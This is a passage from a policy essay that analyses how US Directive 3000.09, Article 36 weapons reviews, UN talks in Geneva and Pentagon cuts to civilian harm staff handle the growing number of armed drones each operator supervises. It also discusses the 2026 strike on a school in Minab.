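In cases of "urgent military need", paragraph 4.2 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review if one of the four reviewing officials requests it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the review and its checklist, so three senior officials no longer have to verify that the weapon has been tested, checked for legality and designed for human judgment. Those general duties still apply because they appear elsewhere in the directive.

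Outsiders know very little about how often any of this happens. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly declining to give such details later that year. Perhaps the review is so demanding that nobody applied, the exemptions are so wide that nobody needed to, or the Pentagon approved weapons in secret. Outsiders cannot cite the review as a safeguard that has worked, because there is no public case in which it did.

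*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included software for recognising targets. The report did not audit senior reviews under 3000.09, but it is relevant to the directive, which requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy.

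### A swarm moves from 1:4 to 1:20

Suppose the Army has a swarm of armed drones in service, with one operator for every four drones. It is short of operators, so it issues a staffing order that assigns twenty drones to each operator. The software, targets and area of operations stay the same. If each drone sends one strike request every half-hour and the operator stays within the 70 per cent limit on busy time used earlier, the time available for each request falls from 5 minutes 15 seconds to 63 seconds. Does the directive require anyone to review the swarm again?

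If the swarm is semi-autonomous, it never had a senior review and still does not need one, because a person selects each target. Under paragraph 2.12.c, combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run operations, need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. That rule would apply if they dealt with the backlog by letting the drones choose targets, but not if an operator simply approved requests faster.

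If the swarm is autonomous and passed the senior review, the changes listed in paragraph 1.2.c(2) can send a modified version back for another review. These are substantial differences in the system's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Staffing is not on the list, and it would be a stretch to call twenty drones per operator a new kind of mission when the drones are doing what they did the week before.

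The testing rules do not cover the order either. Paragraph 3.d requires monitoring for changes in "the system design or operational environment" that call for more tests. The order leaves the design the same, and "operational environment" would normally mean the terrain, the weather and the enemy. Under paragraph 4.1.d(2), which is broader, the reviewers are to verify that a monitoring regime exists to identify and address changes in "use" that could contribute to failures. Giving each operator five times as many drones is plainly a change in use, and failures include human error. So if a swarm had the senior review, somebody should notice the order and respond to it. The text does not require the response to include a new review or test, and the paragraph does not apply to exempt weapons.

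The order might trigger a review only for an operator-supervised swarm defending uncrewed ships. If one operator can no longer stop a bad engagement in time, the swarm is arguably no longer operator-supervised and loses its exemption from review. This assumes the definition requires operators to be able to intervene in practice, a reading a manufacturer would resist.

Paragraph 2.12.a also requires combatant commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing, operator training, tactics and approval. If the Army's manual for the swarm specifies one operator for every four drones, a field commander who is short of people cannot assign one operator to twenty. But the Army writes the manual, so it can change the permitted ratio. The directive therefore restrains improvisation in the field much better than it restrains decisions at headquarters to save money, which are the ones that matter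 in the argument about budget pressure.

### In defence of flexible wording

The Pentagon has good reasons for not setting a fixed number of drones per operator. The previous section's experiments found that one operator could safely handle anywhere from four vehicles to over a hundred, depending on the task. A limit of four, which the earlier studies might have justified, would have barred a single operator from sending twenty drones to map a forest, while a limit of 100 would restrict almost nothing in a city. A limit also tends to become a target, so if the directive allowed ten drones per operator, budget officers would ask why any unit had fewer.

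People also exercise judgment before the moment of firing. The directive mentions commanders as well as operators, and it calls for judgment in planning as well as in use. Before a ship's defensive system fires at incoming missiles, engineers have decided what it can recognise, a captain has decided to switch it on, and someone has checked that no airliners are due. When the crew has only seconds to react, those earlier decisions protect people better than giving a sailor a veto.

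The directive's wording allows senior reviewers to set a strict minimum number of operators for each weapon. They can decide, for example, that a swarm allows appropriate judgment only with at least one operator for every four drones, and write this into their approval. Paragraph 2.12.a would then bind combatant commanders to that ratio. Each weapon's minimum could be based on its own tests, which would be better than a single figure for every weapon.

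I think this is a strong defence of leaving the number out of the directive, but a weaker defence of requiring no number anywhere. Judgment at the planning stage works when planners can foresee what the weapon will meet, and in a town they often cannot. When they rely on an operator to catch surprises, the number of operators matters too. If planners assumed an operator-to-weapon ratio of 1:4 and the service later moves to 1:20, the flexible standard doesn't require anyone to revisit the plan, even though one of its assumptions no longer holds. Some approvals may specify a ratio, but the Pentagon does not publish them, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need such approval.

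### The update ordered in 2026

The current directive may soon be replaced. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated version within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September and described the once obscure policy as the centre of a Washington argument about AI and bombing.

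No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without announcing it. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but does not require it to tell anyone else.

The memorandum requires any update to respect the chain of command and follow four policies: adopting AI faster, adapting commercial technology, assuring that systems work, and accountability. It does not mention the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", either to protect it or to order its removal. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system whose supervisor can veto strikes would meet that definition, even if the supervisor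 approved none of them in advance.

The accountability policy holds commanders responsible at every level, but the duties it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It does not mention the time an operator has to judge a target. The adoption policy directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a hurried official could easily count a minimum staffing level as one.

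Other parts of the memorandum could help operators. It orders a training curriculum on AI and standard methods for testing AI, both within 120 days. A standard test that measured how people perform at the planned ratio would do more for human control than adding another descriptive term to the directive. The yearly review could also help if officials use it to check whether ratios have changed, but they could equally use it to loosen the rules.

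Just Security argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than starting again, on the grounds that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Better definitions would help with staffing only if they covered the operator's capacity. A sharper line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would still leave the 1:20 swarm exempt.

### What a statute would change

Congress has begun to write parts of this policy into law. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the senior review. The Institute for Law & AI considers this one of the act's most important AI provisions. But a staffing order needs no waiver, so the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress of the move from a 1:4 to a 1:20 staffing ratio.

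The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 may go further. A separate Senate bill from June, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would add a section on autonomous weapons to title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces. The policy would be to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, subject to safeguards. Liang reported that the annual bill, which a Senate committee approved the same month, also contains the phrase "maximize uses", alongside its language on human judgment and responsibility. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still pressing Congress to put robust safeguards in the fiscal 2027 act.

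Putting the directive's phrase about human judgment into law would make it harder to remove. At present, a Deputy Secretary can rewrite the directive and a president can order a new one in 90 days. If the phrase were in law, either would need Congress to remove it, and the Deputy Secretary could waive it only if the law allowed. S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would also make definitions more stable by defining "semi-autonomous weapon system" in statute. It refers to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy as it stood on 1 January 2025, so later edits to the strategy would not change the law's meaning.

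Putting "appropriate" into a statute would not make the word more precise. The Pentagon would still decide what is appropriate for each weapon, and judges would be unlikely to overrule its staffing decisions. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973) the Supreme Court refused to let courts supervise the training of the Ohio National Guard, holding that such matters belong to Congress and the president.

Congress could close the gap with a much narrower provision. It could add the number of weapons each operator supervises to the list of changes that require a new review, and apply the requirement to semi-autonomous weapons too. The law would not have to specify a correct ratio. A service that wanted to go from four weapons per operator to 20 would have to show, with real operators and realistic targets, that people could still judge what they were approving. The reviews would take time and money, and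 some would prove unnecessary, but a service could no longer change the human role through a staffing order without a review.

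## Legal reviews of weapons and operator workload

A semi-autonomous swarm does not need the Pentagon's senior review, but it still needs a legal weapons review. In that review, lawyers decide whether a force could lawfully use a weapon, and they do so before the force buys or fields it. If those lawyers checked how many drones each operator would supervise, they could reject a swarm whose operators had no time to judge their targets.

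The international duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of war to the Geneva Conventions. A member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The vast majority of states have joined the Protocol, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The United States has not joined, but it had already set up its own reviews in 1974. The Lieber Institute identifies the current US rules as Directive 2311.01 and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual.

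Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, prepared for the ICRC, writes that the duty to review new weapons arguably binds every state, since no state may use illegal weapons. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, considers whether the duty binds every state when weapons use AI, and what states must review and when.

Under the US procedures Lawand describes, the Judge Advocate General of the service buying a weapon, who is its top lawyer, reviews the weapon before the first production contract. Australia also gave the job to one official. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, whose members could include military doctors, planners and engineers.

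Reviewers first check whether a treaty or custom bans the type of weapon outright, as with poison or lasers designed to blind. If not, they ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a user could aim it at a military target and contain its effects. They can approve the weapon, ask for changes, or attach conditions to its use. Lawand argues that the purchase should stop if they find that the law prohibits the weapon.

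### What reviewers look at

Lawand's list of evidence includes a technical description of the weapon, the accuracy and failure rate of its targeting mechanism, the area it affects, the wounds and deaths it is likely to cause, and the damage to the environment. The list does not include how many people will operate the weapon or how much time they will have for each decision. The guide recommends experts in law, military affairs, health, arms technology and the environment, but none in how operators perform. That omission was natural in 2006, because a lawyer reviewing an artillery shell has little reason to ask how busy the gunner will be.

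The US service rules that Lawand cites have the same emphasis. The Air Force wanted its reviewers to know a weapon's range, speed, shape, materials, fragments and accuracy, and the injuries it would cause. The Army let its Judge Advocate General order experiments, including studies of how projectiles wound. The services have since reissued these rules, so the versions Lawand cites are better evidence of where the practice came from than of what reviewers receive today.

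The Law of War Manual also focuses on the weapon itself. It requires reviewers to consider whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned class. Giving an operator twenty drones instead of four changes none of the answers. A drone that can hit a chosen truck does not become inherently indiscriminate when its operator has to choose quickly. Reviewers may recommend training or doctrine to go with a weapon, so they could recommend a maximum number of drones per operator, but none of the three questions would prompt them to do so.

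Britain's rules on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, call for "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum. The wider British framework commits Britain to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". A British reviewer could fairly decide that forty drones per operator is not appropriate in a city. But these phrases, like the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", are weak because they give no numerical limit on an operator's workload and no way to work one out.

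Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the country to Article 36 legal reviews of weapons. The Cove's essay, one insider's opinion, argues that published doctrine still does not tell commanders what standard to meet when software recommends a strike. In its hypothetical example, an ally's software recommends a strike and the commander has ninety seconds to authorise it, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. The commander improvises a procedure, and the strike happens to go well.

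The essay suggests a new Article 36 review when developers update, retrain or replace the model behind such a tool. That would close one gap, since a retrained model can behave like a different weapon. But a headquarters could still send each commander five times as many recommendations from the same model without triggering a review. Another suggestion is to require a second person to authorise strikes above a set level of risk. This would protect judgment more directly, but it needs more people, which a short-staffed force lacks.

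### A review comes before the staffing decision

Reviewers judge a weapon in its "normal or expected use", a phrase Lawand takes from the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol. They don't have to foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. The limit is reasonable, but it makes the review depend on what planners expect at the time.

Suppose lawyers approve the swarm from the last section when the plan is one operator for every four drones. The drones reach units three years after the Army signs the contract. Two years later, a headquarters short of operators assigns one to every 20 drones. Lawand wants the offices that study, develop, acquire, modify or adopt weapons to initiate new reviews, but a personnel office does none of these things. Reviewers in Norway and Sweden can open a case themselves, but somebody would have to tell them about the staffing order.

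A lawyer could reasonably argue that the state must reopen its review because supervising twenty drones at a time is a new method of warfare. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and Lawand takes methods to include tactics and operating procedures. Whether a weapon passes can depend on how a force uses it. Lawand also recommends another review when new evidence emerges about how a weapon performs in service, and Norway's rules required one if circumstances changed significantly.

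The argument is weaker in the United States, where the rules Lawand cites require reviews of "weapons or weapons systems" but not methods. Lawand also notes that commanders usually apply the rules on protecting civilians case by case in the field, because so much depends on who is near the target. A reviewer in any country can therefore answer that the swarm is lawful as long as commanders use it carefully, which leaves commanders to take that care with however many operators headquarters has given them.

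Reviewers can deal with the ratio better by attaching conditions to their approval than by reopening old cases. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a force could use lawfully in open country but hardly in a town. The reviewer should approve such a weapon with conditions, and the armed forces should write those conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. An overloaded operator poses much the same problem and is also more dangerous in a town, where each target needs its own judgment. A reviewer could approve the swarm for towns at 1:4 or below, and for open desert at 1:20.

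Lawand would also let reviewers order tests, so they could find out whether 1:4 is the right limit. According to a transcript of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Mexico argued that reviews should identify the necessary conditions of use in advance. A maximum ratio would be one such condition.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any reviewer has set such a condition, because states have no duty to publish their findings. However, Lawand reports that most US reviews were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests.

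### The people who do measure workload

Specialists in human systems integration, rather than lawyers, assess operator workload. Their field is the part of weapons engineering that deals with the people in the system, including how many a weapon needs, what skills and training they must have, and whether its controls overload them. An early example is the Army's MANPRINT programme, whose work on Patriot was reviewed by Hawley. Specialists can run simulated missions to measure where operators fall behind, much as Cummings and Mitchell did. Planners also draw up manpower estimates, which forecast how many people it will take to operate and maintain a weapon. An official is far more likely to see the figure 1:20 in one of these documents than in a legal review.

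Engineers study whether the crew can carry out the mission, and manpower planners study how many people it will take. To both, one operator doing the work of five looks like an achievement if the drones still reach their targets. Neither has to check whether the operator had time to notice a family getting out of a targeted truck, unless the requirements include this.

The engineers also lack the power to block a weapon's approval. They report to programme managers and to the officials who approve each stage of a purchase, and those officials weigh a warning about workload against cost, schedule and what the troops say they need. A warning can also fail to reach the officials, as happened after the trials of Patriot's new software.

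So lawyers have a strong ground for halting a purchase but little information about workload, while the specialists who have that information can only advise. A rule could fix this at little expense by requiring the specialists to send the legal reviewer their results, including the ratio they tested and the error rate they found, and to report again if the ratio rose. Civil aviation regulators already consider pilots' workload before certifying an airliner.

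### Whether a shortage of staff is an excuse

Once a weapon is in service, Article 57 of the Protocol applies to each attack. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also take "all feasible precautions" in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Other treaties define feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The US Law of War Manual uses much the same definition.

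If a commander has twenty drones over a town and only one operator, the operator has 63 seconds for each strike request, on the assumptions used earlier. A military lawyer might argue that the shortage lowers the standard, because nobody can do four minutes of checking in 63 seconds, and so 63 seconds of checking is everything feasible. The argument has some merit, because the law has to work for poor armies as well as rich ones. A unit that loses half its operators to shelling overnight has not broken the law by having fewer people to check targets in the morning.

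The argument is mistaken because the number of drones isn't fixed at twenty. The commander decided how many to launch, and Article 57 covers the choice of means. With five drones in the air, the same operator would have more than four minutes per request. The operator can also let a request lapse, and under the Protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A shortage of operators can therefore reduce the number of attacks without reducing the care taken over each one. The main exception is an emergency, such as an assault on the commander's own troops, when waiting would lead to deaths and the military considerations in the definition carry more weight.

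Cheap drones may even raise the legal standard for precautions. A force with drones to spare can keep one over a truck for an hour, which few crewed jets could do. If that is practicable, the law may expect it. But someone has to watch the footage, so this gain also depends on having enough staff.

The opposing argument is that a force must not use an incapacity it created as an excuse, such as a lack of operators after headquarters cut their number to save wages. The ICRC writes of "good faith compliance" with the rules on attack, and an army that had planned for its operators to have no time would struggle to show good faith.

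This principle is attractive but difficult to limit. Any army could have bought better cameras or hired more analysts by spending less on something else, so nearly every budget could breach the law. In addition, Article 57 is addressed to people who plan or decide upon attacks, which on an ordinary reading excludes an official who set a staffing ratio three years earlier.

Together, the objections to each argument suggest a workable rule. On the day of an attack, the commander cannot change how many operators are available but can choose how many drones to launch. A commander who launches more than the operators can properly supervise, when fewer would have been enough, has failed to take a feasible precaution.

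That is a real limit on nominal control, and it applies even if no reviewer considered the ratio. But, like Directive 3000.09, it restrains the commander in the field and not the official who set the ratio. The commander can ground fifteen of the twenty drones, but then has to explain to headquarters why most of the new swarm is not flying. For the limit to work, fear of prosecution would have to outweigh that pressure, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator was too busy to judge a particular target.

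### The talks in Geneva

A new treaty could settle questions that existing law leaves open. States have discussed one in Geneva since 2017, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. The Convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should secure this by limiting an autonomous weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and "the number of engagements" it can undertake autonomously. The draft also called for training, realistic testing and measures against automation bias. It didn't mention operators' workload or how many weapons one person may supervise.

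A cap on engagements could still protect an operator's time, depending on what counts as one weapon. With a cap of two attacks, the supervisor of a twenty-drone swarm could face forty if the cap applies to each drone, but only two if it applies to the whole swarm. The draft described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, which would allow the swarm to count as one weapon but does not require it.

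Under the draft's clause on legal reviews, states should check modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. A staffing order would not trigger that check because it changes the crew, not the weapon. In its statement *Box IV* (2026), the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots called on states to negotiate the draft into a legally binding instrument, but making the clause binding would not extend it to crew changes.

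The definition has a more basic gap. It covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so a swarm that cannot fire until somebody presses a button would stay outside it, even if one person pressed the button for fifty drones. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in September 2026 that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose it was designed for. That is tighter than the Pentagon's definition, which depends partly on what a weapon's makers intend. A company could not take its swarm outside the group's definition by adding an approval button if the drones could also attack without it.

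The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States had refused the term "human control" in March and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The compromise was "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only judgment. Greece preferred the earlier wording but said it could accept the new version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, another United Nations transcript shows. Turkey said the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia said each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. States that read the phrase in these ways could choose any ratio they liked.

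Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was cut from the final report under pressure from Russia, the United States and others: references to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Explainability directly affects workload. An operator with 63 seconds can use them better if the software shows why it picked the truck. If it shows only a score, the operator has to assess the target from scratch or trust the score. The talks seem to have come closest to addressing nominal control in March, when Stop Killer Robots reminded delegates that their central theme was to keep the "quality and substance" of human decisions from eroding, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks.

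Supporters of a treaty hoped that the Convention's Review Conference in November would order negotiations. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's parties. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

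Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

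A limit on the number of weapons per supervisor would fit easily beside the December draft's limits on targets, area, duration and engagements, but governments are unlikely to agree on a figure, given the Russian and Turkish positions. They might more readily accept a duty to review a weapon again when the number per supervisor rises, like the one Congress could impose on the Pentagon, because each state would still choose its own number. Even this duty would do little for operators who approve every strike, unless the drafters also widened the definition to cover weapons that need an operator's approval to fire.

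## US cuts to civilian harm staff and the record of accountability

Anyone judging a strike needs to know who is near the target. An operator can see a building on a screen, but someone else has to find out that it is a school. The Pentagon began hiring people to do this work in 2022, and Congress wrote part of the programme into law. In 2025 a defense secretary who disliked the programme took office, and within about a year nearly nine in ten of those people were gone. The episode is an unusually direct test of whether minimum safeguards survive a change of priorities.

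### What the Pentagon built

Civilian harm mitigation and response is the Pentagon's term for preventing harm to civilians, investigating it when it happens, and responding to the people harmed. Congress took the first step in the fiscal 2019 defence act, which required a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. Press reports of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria prompted the larger reform, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group. In August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025.

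The fiscal 2023 defence act added a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that trains staff, studies past mistakes and keeps data on civilian harm. Section 184 of title 10 requires the secretary to "establish and operate" it and lists nine purposes for it. The Army ran the Center for the whole department. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, the policy that the earlier act had required.

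Most of the new staff worked elsewhere, at headquarters and in the regional commands that run operations. Some mapped where people lived and which buildings and services they depended on. Others served on "red teams", which argue against a planned strike and look for signs that planners have misidentified the target. Assessment cells examined reports of civilian deaths after strikes. CIVIC counted more than 160 people hired by the end of 2024.

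The mapping teams gave commanders information they needed to judge a strike, and the red teams had some power to delay one. Losing these teams doesn't change the operator-to-vehicle ratio, so anyone who measured human control by counting operators would miss the loss.

The civilian harm programme had problems before the cuts. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) reported in May 2026 that parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and that the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. In user tests, the planned database of civilian harm was still unusable. Even so, the inspector general judged seven of the programme's 11 objectives mostly complete by February 2025 and the other four partly complete.

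### How the programme shrank

Early in 2025 the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the heads of the military's commands what to do with the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an investigation by ProPublica, describes three options they received: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, the smallest of the three. The two in charge of nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme.

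Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, pressed to keep its whole team of 16. It warned Hegseth's staff that cutting the team would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". But the Army called the programme redundant and wanted Congress to repeal the law behind it.

In February 2025 the Army and the Pentagon's acting policy chief each sent Hegseth proposals to close the Center or shrink it drastically. On 29 May the department asked Congress to repeal section 184, and in June it removed money and posts across the programme from its budget estimates for fiscal 2026.

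| Part of the programme | Staff before the cuts | Staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All civilian harm staff | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time, by February 2026 |
| Center of Excellence | 40 in January 2025 | 9 at the end of 2025 |
| Central Command | 16, or 10 by another count | 1 |

The Center's figures come from its annual report, which the Pentagon had not released when The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) described it in July. CIVIC counts seven remaining staff at the Center, which matches the number of civilians among the nine. The two starting figures for Central Command may differ because one counts posts and the other counts the people in them. By any of these counts, the command kept fewer than the minimum of nine it had said it needed.

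The inspector general found that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals. Officials had nonetheless dismantled much of the programme in anticipation of an order, while the action plan and the instruction remained official policy. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025, weeks after the proposals were submitted. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red team instructors.

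One defence of the smaller Center is that software can do more of its work, but a quick assessment protects civilians only if someone has the standing to delay a strike because of it. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant built by the Center cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. A defence official also credited a related tool, built on the military's Maven targeting software, with giving civilians a better layer of protection. But an exercise is weak evidence of accuracy in a real city. The Center also lacked the standing to delay strikes, and one official said it was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the spring 2025 strikes in Yemen.

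### What the law protected and what it left open

Congress did not repeal section 184, and the Center still exists. This is a success for the law, because the Army had asked for the Center to be abolished and the Pentagon had formally proposed it. The requirement for a civilian casualty policy also survived. The Pentagon's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (June 2026) still cited Instruction 3000.17 as a basis for what officials may tell the public.

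The Pentagon also continued reporting to Congress and delivered its annual report on civilian casualties in August 2026, according to The Intercept (2026). One official who knew the report's contents called it a "total whitewash", but in it the Pentagon acknowledged that its air campaign in Yemen in the spring of 2025 had killed 153 civilians and wounded 243. The watchdog group Airwars had tracked reports of at least 224 deaths.

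The law set no minimum for the Center's staff or budget, so cutting the staff from 40 people to nine did not breach any staffing requirement in the statute. The law also gave the Center no right to see operations. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general in December 2025 that the nine-person Center still complied with the law because it "continues to operate with dedicated full-time staff". He argued that the department had met the other statute by naming the senior official it requires. The inspector general rejected both arguments because the official must also oversee compliance with the policy, and the Center must carry out the tasks the law assigns to it. The abandoned database alone was supposed to serve three of the Center's nine purposes.

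On Colby's reading, one employee would satisfy the law as well as forty, and the list of nine purposes would mean very little. His reading has some basis, since an office that is open and staffed does operate in the everyday sense. But the word "operate" has the same weakness as "allow" in Directive 3000.09, because both requirements can be met by something that exists without working well.

The inspector general's report concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires, and that it lacked some of the people and tools for full compliance, but it stopped short of finding a violation. The Joint Staff replied that the department already complied with the law. Just Security goes further than the report's wording when it describes the report as finding that the Pentagon *is* violating the law. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services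 Committee, also went further when he accused the Army secretary at a hearing, saying "You are in violation of the law right now", as Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports.

The inspector general also cannot force a change. The office recommended a plan for complying with the two statutes, Colby saw no need for one, and the report lists the recommendation as unresolved. CIVIC worries about the office's independence because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. Any resulting bias would likely favour the department, so the office's criticism of the department probably deserves more weight.

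Congress has more power through its control of funding. For fiscal 2026 it provided $11.6 million that the Pentagon had not requested, according to CIVIC. That was about 16 per cent of the $72.8 million need estimated in a 2024 staffing study. CIVIC could not establish whether the department had spent the money on civilian harm work. CIVIC wants Congress to fund specific posts and to require a civilian harm official at every operational command. Funding for a specific post is easier to defend than funding for a general purpose, because anyone can check whether the post is filled.

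### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

Public information about the cause of the strike on an Iranian school comes largely from unnamed officials. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. US forces were attacking a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, in a story KSL carried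 as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings in the target development software to re-check old intelligence, for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike. The sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed people rather than AI, which had also come under early suspicion.

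None of this is an official finding. By June, the military had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither released the investigation's results nor directly accepted blame, according to an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

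The staff cuts may have contributed. Eleven senators suggested a connection in a letter to Hegseth in April, and CIVIC argues that commands without mapping teams are more likely to rely on old data. Central Command had predicted that it would misidentify more targets if it lost its team, and it entered the war with only one of the team's 16 people left. Mapping teams were meant to record changes such as a building beside a naval base becoming a school.

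But the officials' accounts also point to causes that more staff might not have removed. If the failures went back years, some began before the cuts, perhaps while the programme was growing. If officials bypassed warnings on their own screens because they were in a hurry, they might have bypassed a red team too. One defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. To determine whether the cuts contributed, investigators would have to establish whether anyone was responsible for checking that site before 2025, whether that person left, and whether anyone took over the work. Until they publish an answer, the link remains a plausible allegation.

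The warnings matter for human control even if the cuts played no part. A system alerted people that the information was old, and by these accounts they had the power to stop and check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty under Article 57 of the 1977 Protocol. A fixed building such as a school is much easier to re-check than a moving truck, and it will still be there the next day, so it is hard to argue that nobody had time.

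The cuts had a clearer effect after the strikes. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. When a senator asked about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, he said the command had not looked into them. Five days later he told the House that he and his team had reviewed the reports over the weekend and that only the Minab report matched a US strike. Just Security considers that review inconsistent with the Pentagon's assessment procedures. When Airwars tried to submit similar reports about Venezuela, Southern Command had no system for receiving them, and the Pentagon sent the group to the shrunken Center.

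If nobody examines past strikes, commanders cannot learn how often their operators are wrong. They then cannot interpret a near-zero refusal rate among operators, one of the warning signs described earlier. The June 2026 rules on casualty figures add to the difficulty. Under them, officials who lack credible information should say that the department cannot provide an assessment. This is sensible, but officials will have to say it often because so few people are left to gather the information.

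### Kunduz and Kabul

Defenders of current policy also expect commanders to stay careful because they could face an inquiry. The inquiries into two American strikes in Afghanistan show what conduct gets punished.

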